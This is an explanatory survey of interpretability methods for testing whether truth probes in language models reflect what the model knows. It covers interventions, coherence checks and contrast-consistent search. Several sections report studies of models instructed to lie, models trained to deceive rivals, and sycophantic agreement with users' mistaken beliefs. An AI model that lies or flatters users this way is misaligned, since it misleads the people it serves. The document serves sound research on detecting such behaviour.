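Suppose a model assigns a claim a 90% probability of being true, or odds of 9 to 1, and a source that is right 80% of the time denies it. The new odds are 9 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 2.25, or 69%, so the model should still accept the claim. If the source is right 95% of the time, the odds fall to 9 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.47, or 32%, and the model should reject the claim.

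*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that weights claims by reliability in this way. When the system gave every claim the same reliability, it drifted towards claims that were repeated or recent. Estimating reliability from how confidently each claim was worded helped when confident claims tended to be true, and hurt when the experimenters worded the false claims confidently instead. A speaker's motives matter too. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) argues that testimony against the speaker's usual position can deserve extra weight, although nobody has settled how much.

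 *Epistemic Constitutionalism* adds that this reasoning works only if the speaker really made the claim.

Current models respond to a source's reliability. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took exam questions that four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, had answered correctly, and added a claim endorsing a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy of the claim's source increased. They followed the user's mistaken belief about as often when only a private grader would see the answer, so a tendency to please the user is unlikely to be the main explanation.

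A model that resists a user's suggestions isn't necessarily judging them well. In another comparison, half the claims corrected an answer that the model had got wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and the same suggestions from a trustworthy source only 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge an update by the support available at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless claim is sometimes true.

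The way a piece of evidence is introduced can signal how reliable it is. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) asked models for the probability of an everyday conclusion before and after a sentence that strengthened or weakened it. It measured movement as half the gap between the two later probabilities, so a conclusion rated 80% after the strengthening sentence and 40% after the weakening one has moved 20 points. Average movement was in the right direction in all 15 setups, by 16 to 29 points. Introducing the sentence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something learned reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 setups. Some discount for hearsay is sensible, but the phrase should not make movement in the wrong direction more common, as it did in several setups. The data specifies only the right direction, so it can't show whether the models moved too far or not far enough.

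*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) points out that following a false passage is acceptable when the task is to report what the passage states, but not when the task is to state facts. Experimenters therefore have to decide in advance whether "true" means true according to the text or true in the world.

### How far models follow the text over their memory

Studies of conflicts between context and memory measure how often a model's answer follows each, and their results vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts a 2021 study in which models ignored a contradicting passage about 47% of the time with a 2024 study in which they followed one about 96% of the time. The 2021 study swapped names inside existing passages, which left inconsistencies a model could detect. The 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

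Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 factual questions. When a single contradicting sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had first given their own answer, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and the models resisted the contradiction more often on well-known facts. Whether a model follows a single contradicting sentence therefore tells us little about what it had stored, since the same model may stick to the fact once it has stated it.

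Models also struggle to ignore a passage when told to. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, identified questions on which a model gave the same answer under several wordings, then asked it to answer from its own knowledge with a passage present. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its answer, 71.8% when the passage made an implausible contradicting claim, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Plausible contradictions are good cases in which to look for latent knowledge, because the model has shown that it has an answer and is told to give it, but usually gives a different one. If a middle-layer reading kept the original answer in these cases, it would be hard to dismiss as a failure to follow the task.

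Fouilhé and colleagues show that such measurements can change greatly with the prompt. Changing the form of the question altered how often Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital by up to 95 percentage points. Placing 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the false statement from 29% to 93%, but lowered that rate in some other models. The researchers also tested what each model could recall without a conflict. Some small models could not name the author of any book in the test, so they were not overriding any knowledge when they followed a false statement about an author.

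Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, use a finer measure than the final choice:

contextual gain = log P(right answer with the passage) − log P(right answer without it)

If a passage raises the right answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the gain is 0.47, and if it lowers the probability to 0.1, the gain is −1.61. The gain picks up changes too small to alter the answer, and comparing a relevant passage with an irrelevant one gives the control the evidence test needs. The control matters more for some models than for others. On trivia questions, an irrelevant passage lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 70.8% to 57.9%, but Gemma 2 9B's only from 74.9% to 72.7%. Misleading passages lowered both models' accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

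Liu and colleagues also built a score from internal signals by subtracting a measure of the model's reliance on memory from a measure of its reliance on the passage. The score was higher for the correct passage than for the misleading one in 79% of cases, averaged over four models. When asked directly, the models reported more confidence with the correct passage in only about 20% of cases, although ties counted as failures. The internal score may work by detecting a conflict between the passage and the model's memory. If so, it would not help detect a false passage about something the model had never learned.

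### Readings that only echo the text

A probe can pass the evidence test by tracking only whether a statement fits the preceding text. The probe reversals over long conversations already raised this possibility. Such a probe's reading would rise after supporting premises and fall after contradicting ones, even if every premise were false. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

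Some changes to the evidence can distinguish a reading that weighs the evidence from one that only echoes the text. A reading that echoes the text should respond equally to reliable and unreliable sources, and it should be less accurate when the premises support an answer only through several steps of inference. Besides changing the text, Schouten and colleagues altered the hidden state of a premise and checked whether the reading for the hypothesis changed with it.

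## Test three: does the model use the representation?

A representation can respond correctly to evidence and still have no effect on what the model does next. To test whether the model uses it, an experimenter alters the representation during a run and checks whether the later computation changes.

### Why a readable feature may do nothing

Later layers may not use a feature that a probe detects, because each layer reads the hidden state through its own weights. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, a and b, where b is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. A probe can read b perfectly, but if the model's answer depends only on 3a + 0b, setting b to 0 for every statement would not change any answers.

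Real models show similar gaps. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) measured how well a linear readout could recover hierarchical relations between words, and how strongly edits along the same directions controlled the model's word predictions. Two Llama models scored fairly well on both measures. In Qwen3 14B, the readout often worked, but the edits had little effect.

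There is also a reason to expect models to use a truth signal. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, point out that false statements cluster. In a set of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that recognizes one falsehood can therefore predict the next more accurately. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on sequences with this property, the models memorized the facts first and developed a truth direction much later. At roughly the time this direction appeared, the models began to give the right answer a lower probability after a false statement, so the truth signal was useful to them for predicting falsehoods.

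### Removing, copying and pushing

An experimenter can remove a feature by deleting the part of the hidden state that lies along its direction. If v is a direction of length one, the edit is:

new h = h − (v · h) v

If removing the component along v changes the answer, the model's computation depended on something in that component, so removal tests necessity. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues removed directions found by probes and measured how much the model's performance changed. If the answer stays the same, the model may not use the feature, or it may have another copy elsewhere.

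In copying, usually called activation patching, the experimenter saves a hidden state from a source run and puts it in place of the matching state in a target run. If the target's answer changes to the source's, the copied state is sufficient to carry the difference between the two prompts, given everything else in the target run. Copying a state from a run with a wrong answer into a run with a right one is closer to a test of necessity, because it shows whether the right answer depended on the overwritten state.

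Pushing adds a multiple of a direction:

new h = h + αv

This test shows that moving along v is sufficient to change the answer, but not that the model relies on v in ordinary runs.

A normalized effect makes results comparable across models and prompts. For true/false questions, let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Then:

normalized effect = (D after the intervention − D in the target run) / (D in the source run − D in the target run)

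Suppose D averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and a push raises the average for false statements to 0.5. The effect is (0.5 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.79, so the push covers 79% of the gap between the two averages. An effect of 0 means the push left the average for false statements unchanged, and 1 means it raised that average to the level of true statements. Values below 0 and above 1 are also possible.

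### Making a model treat false statements as true

The best-known early experiment, in Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), combined copying and pushing. They first looked for the hidden states that affected the model's answer. They gave the model a prompt with two labeled examples followed by the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", which it had to call true or false. They then copied in states one at a time from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of states affected the answer. The first was at the city's name and probably represented the city. The second was at the end of the prompt and encoded the answer the model was about to give. The third was at the end of the statement and its punctuation, where Marks and Tegmark suspected that the model stored whether the statement was true.

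They then pushed this third group along truth directions from several probes, scaling each push so that, by the probe's measure, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. They tested the pushes on claims about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", although most probes had been trained on statements about cities or numbers.

The table gives normalized effects for two ways of finding the direction: logistic regression, and the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements.

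| Training text | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
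| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model, one of the directions they learned from cities had about six times the effect of the other on false statements (0.77 against 0.13). A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses its direction.

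The result in the last row complicates the claim that the model uses truth. The direction in that row came from text with no factual content, which ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. In the 70B model, it made false statements look true more effectively than the direction learned from cities did. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish test set. The interventions may therefore have worked partly by making a statement seem plausible. Repeating the experiment on negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is −0.89, would help to separate truth from probability.

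### Moving a premise

If shifting a statement's hidden state changes the model's verdict on that statement, the shift may only have moved the state towards the word "TRUE". Schouten and colleagues avoided this problem by shifting one sentence and measuring the effect on another. In Llama2-13b, they shifted the hidden states of the premises of grade-school science questions towards falsehood in layers 8 to 14, then applied the probe to the hypothesis that followed. The size of each shift was the distance between the average hidden states for true and false statements.

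Readings fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that the premises supported and rose for hypotheses that the premises contradicted. The rise is more informative, because both readings would have fallen if attention had merely carried the push from one sentence to the next. The opposite changes suggest that the model combined the premise's position along the truth direction with the logical relation between the sentences.

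Ten points is a modest effect, and Schouten and colleagues conclude only that the direction is one of the things that carry a premise's influence. They also measured the effect on a probe, so the experiment shows that one representation affects another, but not that either affects the model's answers. They edited the state at the word "correct", which the prompt attached to each premise, so the push may have partly changed how the model read that label.

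### Copying honest states into lying runs

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) studied a model that was prompted to lie. The test used only easy true/false statements that a smaller model answered correctly and confidently. LLaMA-2-70b-chat could get 95% or more right with an honest prompt, but often got less than 5% right with the best lying prompts.

Campbell and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads from honest runs into lying runs on the same statements, over the last 25 tokens. Copying all the heads in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Copying only 46 of those heads, 0.9% of the model's heads, raised it to 83%. Accuracy on these statements was 4.4% with the lying prompt and 96.2% with the honest prompt, so the normalized effect is (83.0 − 4.4) / (96.2 − 4.4) = 0.86. Copying the same heads' outputs from lying runs into honest ones lowered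 accuracy to 19.5%. The heads had been selected using 50 science statements, and the effect was weaker on other topics, where copying honest outputs into lying runs gave accuracies between 40% and 72%.

This result shows where the instruction to lie takes effect, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses a representation of truth. Only the instruction differed between the two runs, so the copied outputs may have carried "answer honestly", or the finished answer, instead of the statement's truth value. The accuracy below 5% under the best lying prompts is better evidence, because a model could hardly answer wrongly on both true and false statements without using information about which were which.

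Campbell and colleagues also trained probes on honest runs and tested them on lying ones. In early-to-middle layers, many of the probes transferred well. After about layer 23, some fell to 10% accuracy, and the directions learned from honest and lying runs were nearly opposite. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model estimates the truth and then negates it around layers 19 to 23.

A later experiment suggests another explanation for the reversal. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a model should report a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to play it, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals at the last layer. A probe trained on both kinds had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same hidden states. The truth and the expected answer coincide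 in conversations with allies and in honest runs, as they do in the "Alice" prompts of Mallen and colleagues, so a probe trained on such data may learn either. The late reversal in the lying runs might mean that the probes trained on honest runs had been tracking the answer the model was about to give, while the truth remained readable along another direction.

### When the right answer is inside and the output is wrong

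If a middle layer represents a film review as friendly and the model still outputs "negative", the representation may have been outvoted by other influences, it may have been ignored, or the model may have used it to produce the false answer. A simple formula shows how to separate these cases:

score for "positive" = w · t + c

Here t is +1 if the model represents the review as friendly and −1 if hostile, w is the weight t has in the output, and c stands for everything else in the prompt. The model outputs "positive" if the score is above zero. In each row below, the model starts with the same wrong answer to a friendly review.

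| What happened | Formula | Normal run (t = 1) | Representation removed (t = 0) | Representation flipped (t = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outvoted | t − 3 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Ignored | 0t − 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Used to produce the false answer | −2t | −2 | 0 | 2 |

If a representation favors the right answer but other representations outweigh it, removing it makes the wrong answer even more probable. If the model relies on the representation to produce the false answer, removing it makes the model answer at random, and flipping it makes the output "positive". In both cases the model uses the representation, even though its output is wrong.

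*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts on which Minerva-7B suppressed a true answer. Removing the direction of a probe that detected falsehood restored the true answer on none of them, while removing the direction of the false answer's token restored it on 11. So the probe's direction was not keeping the false answers in place. But the predictions above imply that removing an outvoted truth signal would not restore the truth either, so this result does not show that the model ignored the signal. Removing the heads that copy false labels, as Halawi and colleagues did, also cannot separate the three cases, because it changes c and leaves t unchanged.

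Before applying any of this, the experimenter should check that the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the truthful one. Models usually sample their words from their probabilities, so they can give a false answer even when the truthful one is more probable. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes false reports of this kind. Where the sampling method allowed a false answer, about one response in five was false.

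Sycophantic models, which agree with a user's mistakes, are the most studied candidates for cases where a model uses its knowledge but other influences outweigh it. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found in twelve models that many of the attention heads that respond most strongly to false statements also respond most strongly to a user's mistaken opinion. Zeroing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, so the heads had evidently been reducing agreement. Its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* similarly suggests that sycophantic models give the user's position too much weight.

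The jump to 81% comes from cases where the model had disagreed with the user, so it shows that the signal often prevents agreement. Pandey's title concerns the other 28%, where the model agreed from the start. To show that the signal was present but overridden in those cases, one would have to check whether zeroing the heads made agreement even more likely there.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found a different pattern. They used multiple-choice science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly until the user endorsed a wrong option. With the user's opinion in the prompt, the logit lens gave each of the four options a probability near 25% until layer 16, after which the probability of the user's option rose sharply. On average, the right answer did not become the most probable option in earlier layers and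 then get overtaken.

To find out when the opinion took effect, Chen and colleagues copied states from plain runs into two kinds of target run: runs that contained the opinion, and runs without it that swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one, so that the model's answer changed for a legitimate reason. Copying had almost no effect before layer 17 in the letter-swapped runs, but began to have an effect around layer 12 in the opinion runs. The opinion had therefore reached the final token before the model looked up an answer, and it steered the lookup towards the wrong option. Removing a small set of early heads that carried the opinion greatly reduced sycophancy and left accuracy on plain questions largely intact.

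*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) copied late-layer states from runs without an opinion in the prompt into runs with one, which reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%. It concluded that opinions override what the model has learned. But the copied states may have supplied the right answer, as in Liu's experiment with mislabeled animals.

Pandey's findings are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, because a model can detect that a claim is wrong without retrieving the right answer, just as a person may be sure that Sydney is not Australia's capital without remembering Canberra. The kind of pressure also matters. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", Chen and colleagues found that a separate set of heads suppressed the model's original correct answer, which is much closer to outvoting.

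It is hardest to show that a model **ignores** a representation, because the evidence is an intervention that has no effect. In Jayabahu's game, the trained model lied to rivals every time, so it must have used the secret bit. Yet pushing along the direction that read the bit perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. From that result alone, the bit would appear unused. The prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have found a leftover copy while the model used another. In a second version, which was only instructed to lie, the direction that was bad at reading the truth changed the answers much more than the one that was good at it.

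Ying and colleagues shifted Llama-8B's activations along several truth directions on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-probability gap between the right answer and a wrong one by 0.05 on average, making the right answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction, which classified every kind of truth well, lowered the gap by 0.07. None of the directions had much effect on the cases that matter here, the questions where the model initially gave the wrong answer a higher probability.

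Ravfogel and colleagues had more success with a different kind of error. When they asked Llama3-8B which language someone speaks, the right answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. Steering the model towards truth at layer 11 tended to raise the right answer's probability again. The model may have known these answers but given them less probability because of the false sentences, whereas it may never have known the answers to many of the questions it got wrong in the experiment by Ying and colleagues.

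**The model may use the representation to produce the false answer.** Systematic lying and swapped labels both seem to require this, because a model can't consistently reverse the labels without telling friendly reviews from hostile ones. The behavioral sign is accuracy well below chance on both classes, as in the lying runs of Campbell and colleagues. A model that favored "negative" would be wrong about friendly reviews but right about hostile ones. The sign isn't useful if the prompt itself identifies the wrong answer, for example by including a user's mistaken opinion.

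*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) traced some of the steps by which a model lies. When a model was instructed to lie, it used certain tokens with no role in the question to collect information about the question's subject (for example, "Australia") around layer 10 and about the instruction around layers 11 and 12. It then moved the result to the final token at about layer 13. Blocking these steps disrupted lying, and comparison runs on truthful prompts indicated that the tokens had this role only in lying.

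Even here, the model may not need to represent the truth. To call a friendly review "negative", it has to represent that the review is friendly, but it doesn't have to represent that "positive" would have been the right label. It may instead use the evidence from which the truth follows.

### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention can create a hidden state that would never arise in an ordinary run, so the model's response may be weak evidence of its normal behavior. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such states across a wide range of methods and noted that some experiments multiply a feature by as much as 15. Some of these states are harmless because the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. Experimenters can reduce the problem by keeping pushes within the range seen in real runs, and by replacing a feature with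 its value from another input instead of zeroing it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a method for choosing the replacement value that distorts the model least.

An edit of normal size can still activate a path that the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a tiny network. In a numerical version, the network receives an input x and computes three internal values: h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. Its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The formula doesn't include h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so the output comes entirely from h₃.

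Suppose the target run has x = 1 and the source run has x = 5. The experimenter copies from the source to the target only the part of the state along a direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. This splits the difference of 4 in h₁ between them, raising each by 2. The target's state becomes (3, 2, 1) and its output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the source run. The copy worked by switching on h₂, even though it appears to have found the feature that controls the output.

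Copying h₁ and h₂ in full exposes the mistake, because h₂ is zero in the source too and the output stays at 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recommends this comparison and cites a real case in which a misleading direction in one layer reduced a measure of the model's preference by 46.7%, while for the layer's whole output the figure was −8%. A larger effect from the part than from the whole suggests an illusion but doesn't prove one, since a direction that the original researchers had validated also showed this pattern. Another check is to delete the part of the direction that later layers cannot read and repeat the edit. If the effect remains, the direction is probably genuine. Researchers still disagree about how common the illusion is in practice, and some argue that effects of this kind can be meaningful.

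A push may also work through a feature other than truth, as the direction learned from likely and unlikely text shows, or it may favor one answer. Jayabahu added the same push on every trial, so even a large effect could have come from a general preference for one value of the bit. Pushing towards "true" on some trials and "false" on others, and changing which letter stands for each answer, would help rule out such a preference. As a control for interventions on heads, Pandey edited random heads with equally large output weights.

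The same push can have opposite effects in different contexts. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing along one direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the long conversation about chakras. The reversal did not occur in the conversation about consciousness. An experimenter therefore has to test a direction in the context where the claim about latent knowledge applies.

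Finally, removing a representation from one place can leave the model's behavior unchanged because the model has a backup. In the largest models Pandey tested, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages no longer had a clear effect, but removing the associated direction from the hidden state raised sycophantic agreement in Llama-3.3-70B by 27 percentage points. A null result from one removal method is therefore weak evidence that a large model does not use the information.

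### Changing the truth and keeping the default fixed

Most of these experiments compare a true statement with a false one, or a plain prompt with a misleading one, and the default answer can change along with the truth. For example, "Toronto is in Canada" is true, but it is also more familiar than the false statement "Chicago is in Canada". A better design changes the truth while keeping the question-blind prior and the context-free answer the same.

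The film reviews allow this if each prompt begins by defining the labels. Half the prompts give the labels their ordinary meanings, and the other half swap them, so that "negative" means the reviewer liked the film.

| Run | Review | Labels | Context-free answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Friendly | Ordinary | Positive | Positive |
| B | Friendly | Swapped | Positive | Negative |
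| C | Hostile | Ordinary | Negative | Negative |
| D | Hostile | Swapped | Negative | Positive |

Both definitions contain the same words, and replacing the review with content-free text would show whether the two definitions produce the same prior. The experimenter then trains a probe on all four kinds of run to find a candidate direction, and copies only the part of the hidden state along that direction, because copying the whole state would transfer information about the review and the definition along with any answer.

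| What the direction carries | Copy from A into B | Copy from A into D |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Output changes | Output stays the same |
| The context-free answer | Output stays the same | Output changes |
| The meaning of the labels | Output changes | Output changes |
| Nothing the model uses | Output stays the same | Output stays the same |

Existing experiments contain pieces of this design. Chen and colleagues swapped answer letters. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) used pairs of questions that differ only in the direction of causation they ask about, then swapped the component along a probe's direction. In one of Jayabahu's tasks, the model had to compare the lengths of two queues, and a rule that varied between prompts determined which result counted as 1. A probe could not read the resulting bit until after layer 16, but by layer 4 it could read a bit stated in the prompt.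 The delay suggests the probe was reading something the model had worked out, not a copy of the input.

If the model answers correctly, its output matches the correct answer in all four runs, so a direction that carries only the coming output would also produce the first row. An instruction to lie makes the output differ from the correct answer. In run B the correct answer is "negative", so a model told to lie outputs "positive". The experimenter can then copy the component into this run from an honest version of run A, where the correct answer and the output are both "positive". If the direction carries the truth and the model uses it to lie, the output should change to "negative". If the direction carries only the coming output, it should stay "positive".

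## Test four: does the reading fit with related beliefs?

The fourth test compares a probe's readings for logically connected statements, without changing the model's computation. If the probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris is not in France" a probability of 0.6, the two readings cannot both reflect a single consistent belief.

### Counting violations

A readout is coherent if its probabilities obey the rules of logic and probability. Three rules cover most experiments:

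p(A) + p(not A) = 1

p(A and B) ≤ p(A), and p(A and B) ≤ p(B)

if A entails B, then p(A) ≤ p(B)

Herrmann and Levinstein also require the readout to be rich, meaning that it works on logical combinations of sentences as well as simple ones. An experimenter needs a rich readout to check the first two rules, but can check the third on simple sentences. The readings below are invented.

| Statement | Reading |
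|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.90 |
| Paris is not in France | 0.25 |
| Proust was French | 0.70 |
| Paris is in France and Proust was French | 0.80 |
| Paris is in Europe | 0.85 |

The first two readings add up to 1.15, which is 0.15 too high. The conjunction is 0.10 more probable than the statement about Proust alone. Since France is in Europe, the last reading should be at least 0.90, but it is 0.05 lower. All three checks fail, by 0.10 on average.

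Betting losses can measure the size of a violation. Someone who trusted the first two readings would pay 90 cents for a bet that returns $1 if Paris is in France, and 25 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it isn't. They would spend $1.15 and get back $1, losing 15 cents whether or not Paris is in France. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes defining understanding in language models as resistance to Dutch books.

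The size of a mismatch matters because almost no readings pass an exact test. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* checked four inequalities linking a probe's readings for single statements to those for sentences of the form "Given x, P". At most 0.206% of the pairs satisfied all four in any combination of model and subject. But the test allowed an error of only one part in a hundred million, so it treated a negligible mismatch the same as a flat contradiction.

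A readout can also score well without committing to an answer. For example, one that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 passes all three checks above. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) penalizes a statement and its negation only when their probabilities add up to more than one, so a model that gives both 0.1 gets a perfect score. The paper therefore reports the sum as a measure of how much the model commits to an answer.

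Whether the negation check catches a question-blind prior depends on what the prior favors. A readout that favors "true" might give 0.7 to both "the review is positive" and "the review is negative", which adds up to 1.4, so it would fail. A readout that favors "positive" would give them 0.7 and 0.3 for every review, which adds up to 1, so it would pass.

### Coherence as a training signal

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses the negation check to find a truth direction without truth labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps.

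1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's hidden state at the end of each text.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs.

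loss = [p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is the consistency loss and the second is the confidence loss.

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe trained on the consistency loss alone could get a perfect score by outputting 0.5 for every input, and one trained on the confidence loss alone could do so by outputting 0. Only confident, opposite readings make both terms small, so the probe's readings don't measure the model's degree of confidence. Even if a model were only 60% sure of an answer, readings of 0.99 and 0.01 would give a lower loss than 0.6 and 0.4.

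The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the higher score, so no probe could score below 50%. They point out that conjunctions could identify the true end without labels. If two statements fall at opposite ends, one of them is false, so the claim that both are true is also false, and the end where it falls should be the false end.

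Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their tendency to favor certain labels. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Changing the prompt affected the accuracy of CCS about half as much as it affected the models' answers.

In an experiment similar to Halawi and colleagues' false demonstrations, Burns and colleagues began each prompt with absurd answers to unrelated questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The other models' accuracy fell little or not at all. Beginning with correct answers had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the extra text may have lowered its accuracy without leading it to imitate falsehoods.

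The 83.8% came from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. In the decoder, which writes the answer, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. An early reading was again more accurate than a late one, but it could again have been a context-free answer, because the absurd text never changed which answer was right.

### Sentences with "not" in them

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS and an earlier method from Azaria and Mitchell that used truth labels. Azaria and Mitchell's training statements contained few negations. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30B and tested it on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then trained new probes on data that also included the original version of every test sentence and 550 negated statements about companies.

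| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify a negated sentence correctly only when it misclassified the original, so it would score a little under 20%. A probe for truth would still score above 80%. These probes scored in between, which suggests that they had learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training sentences but that negation did not reliably reverse.

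CCS also has this problem, even though it trains on negations. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs made of a simple sentence and its negation. The loss was close to zero, between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, the probe's average reading was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect "not", which satisfies the loss because exactly one sentence in each pair contains a negation.

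Subtracting the averages should have hidden that difference. The figures come from a small neural network, which can detect differences that remain after the subtraction more easily than a linear probe can. But Levinstein and Herrmann reported the same low accuracy across a variety of set-ups.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* argues that when probes failed on negated statements, the models were at fault. It trained four kinds of probe on labeled affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. In the stronger models, the kind of probe made little difference. Probes trained on single facts also beat chance on conjunctions and disjunctions in Llama-3.1-8B.

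The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. Levinstein and Herrmann probed only the last eight or so of LLaMA's 60 layers, while the later paper used the layer that best separated true from false, which was the 12th, 13th or 33rd depending on the model. The later paper also set a lenient standard, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks negated sentences against each other. A probe could rank them perfectly and still give "Paris is in France" 0.9 and its negation 0.6.

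### Any feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a more general objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that, for any yes/no feature of the questions, a probe can report that feature and achieve a perfect CCS loss.

1. Pick a feature, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
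2. Give the "Yes" text the reading h and the "No" text the reading 1 − h.
3. The two readings add up to one, so the consistency loss is 0.
4. One of the readings is 0, so the confidence loss is 0.
5. CCS answers a question by averaging p(yes) and 1 − p(no). Both equal h, so the answer is h.

This probe would answer "Are cats mammals?" by counting letters, and no probe could have a lower loss.

A second theorem covers probes whose readings are not exactly 0 or 1. Any trained probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers by replacing both of its readings with one minus their value wherever its answer differs from the chosen one. For example, readings of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which flips the answer but leaves the consistency loss at 0.01. The original confidence loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards readings near 0 but not readings near 1. Farquhar and colleagues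 regard this as an unmotivated bias and use a version that rewards both equally, under which the total loss doesn't change.

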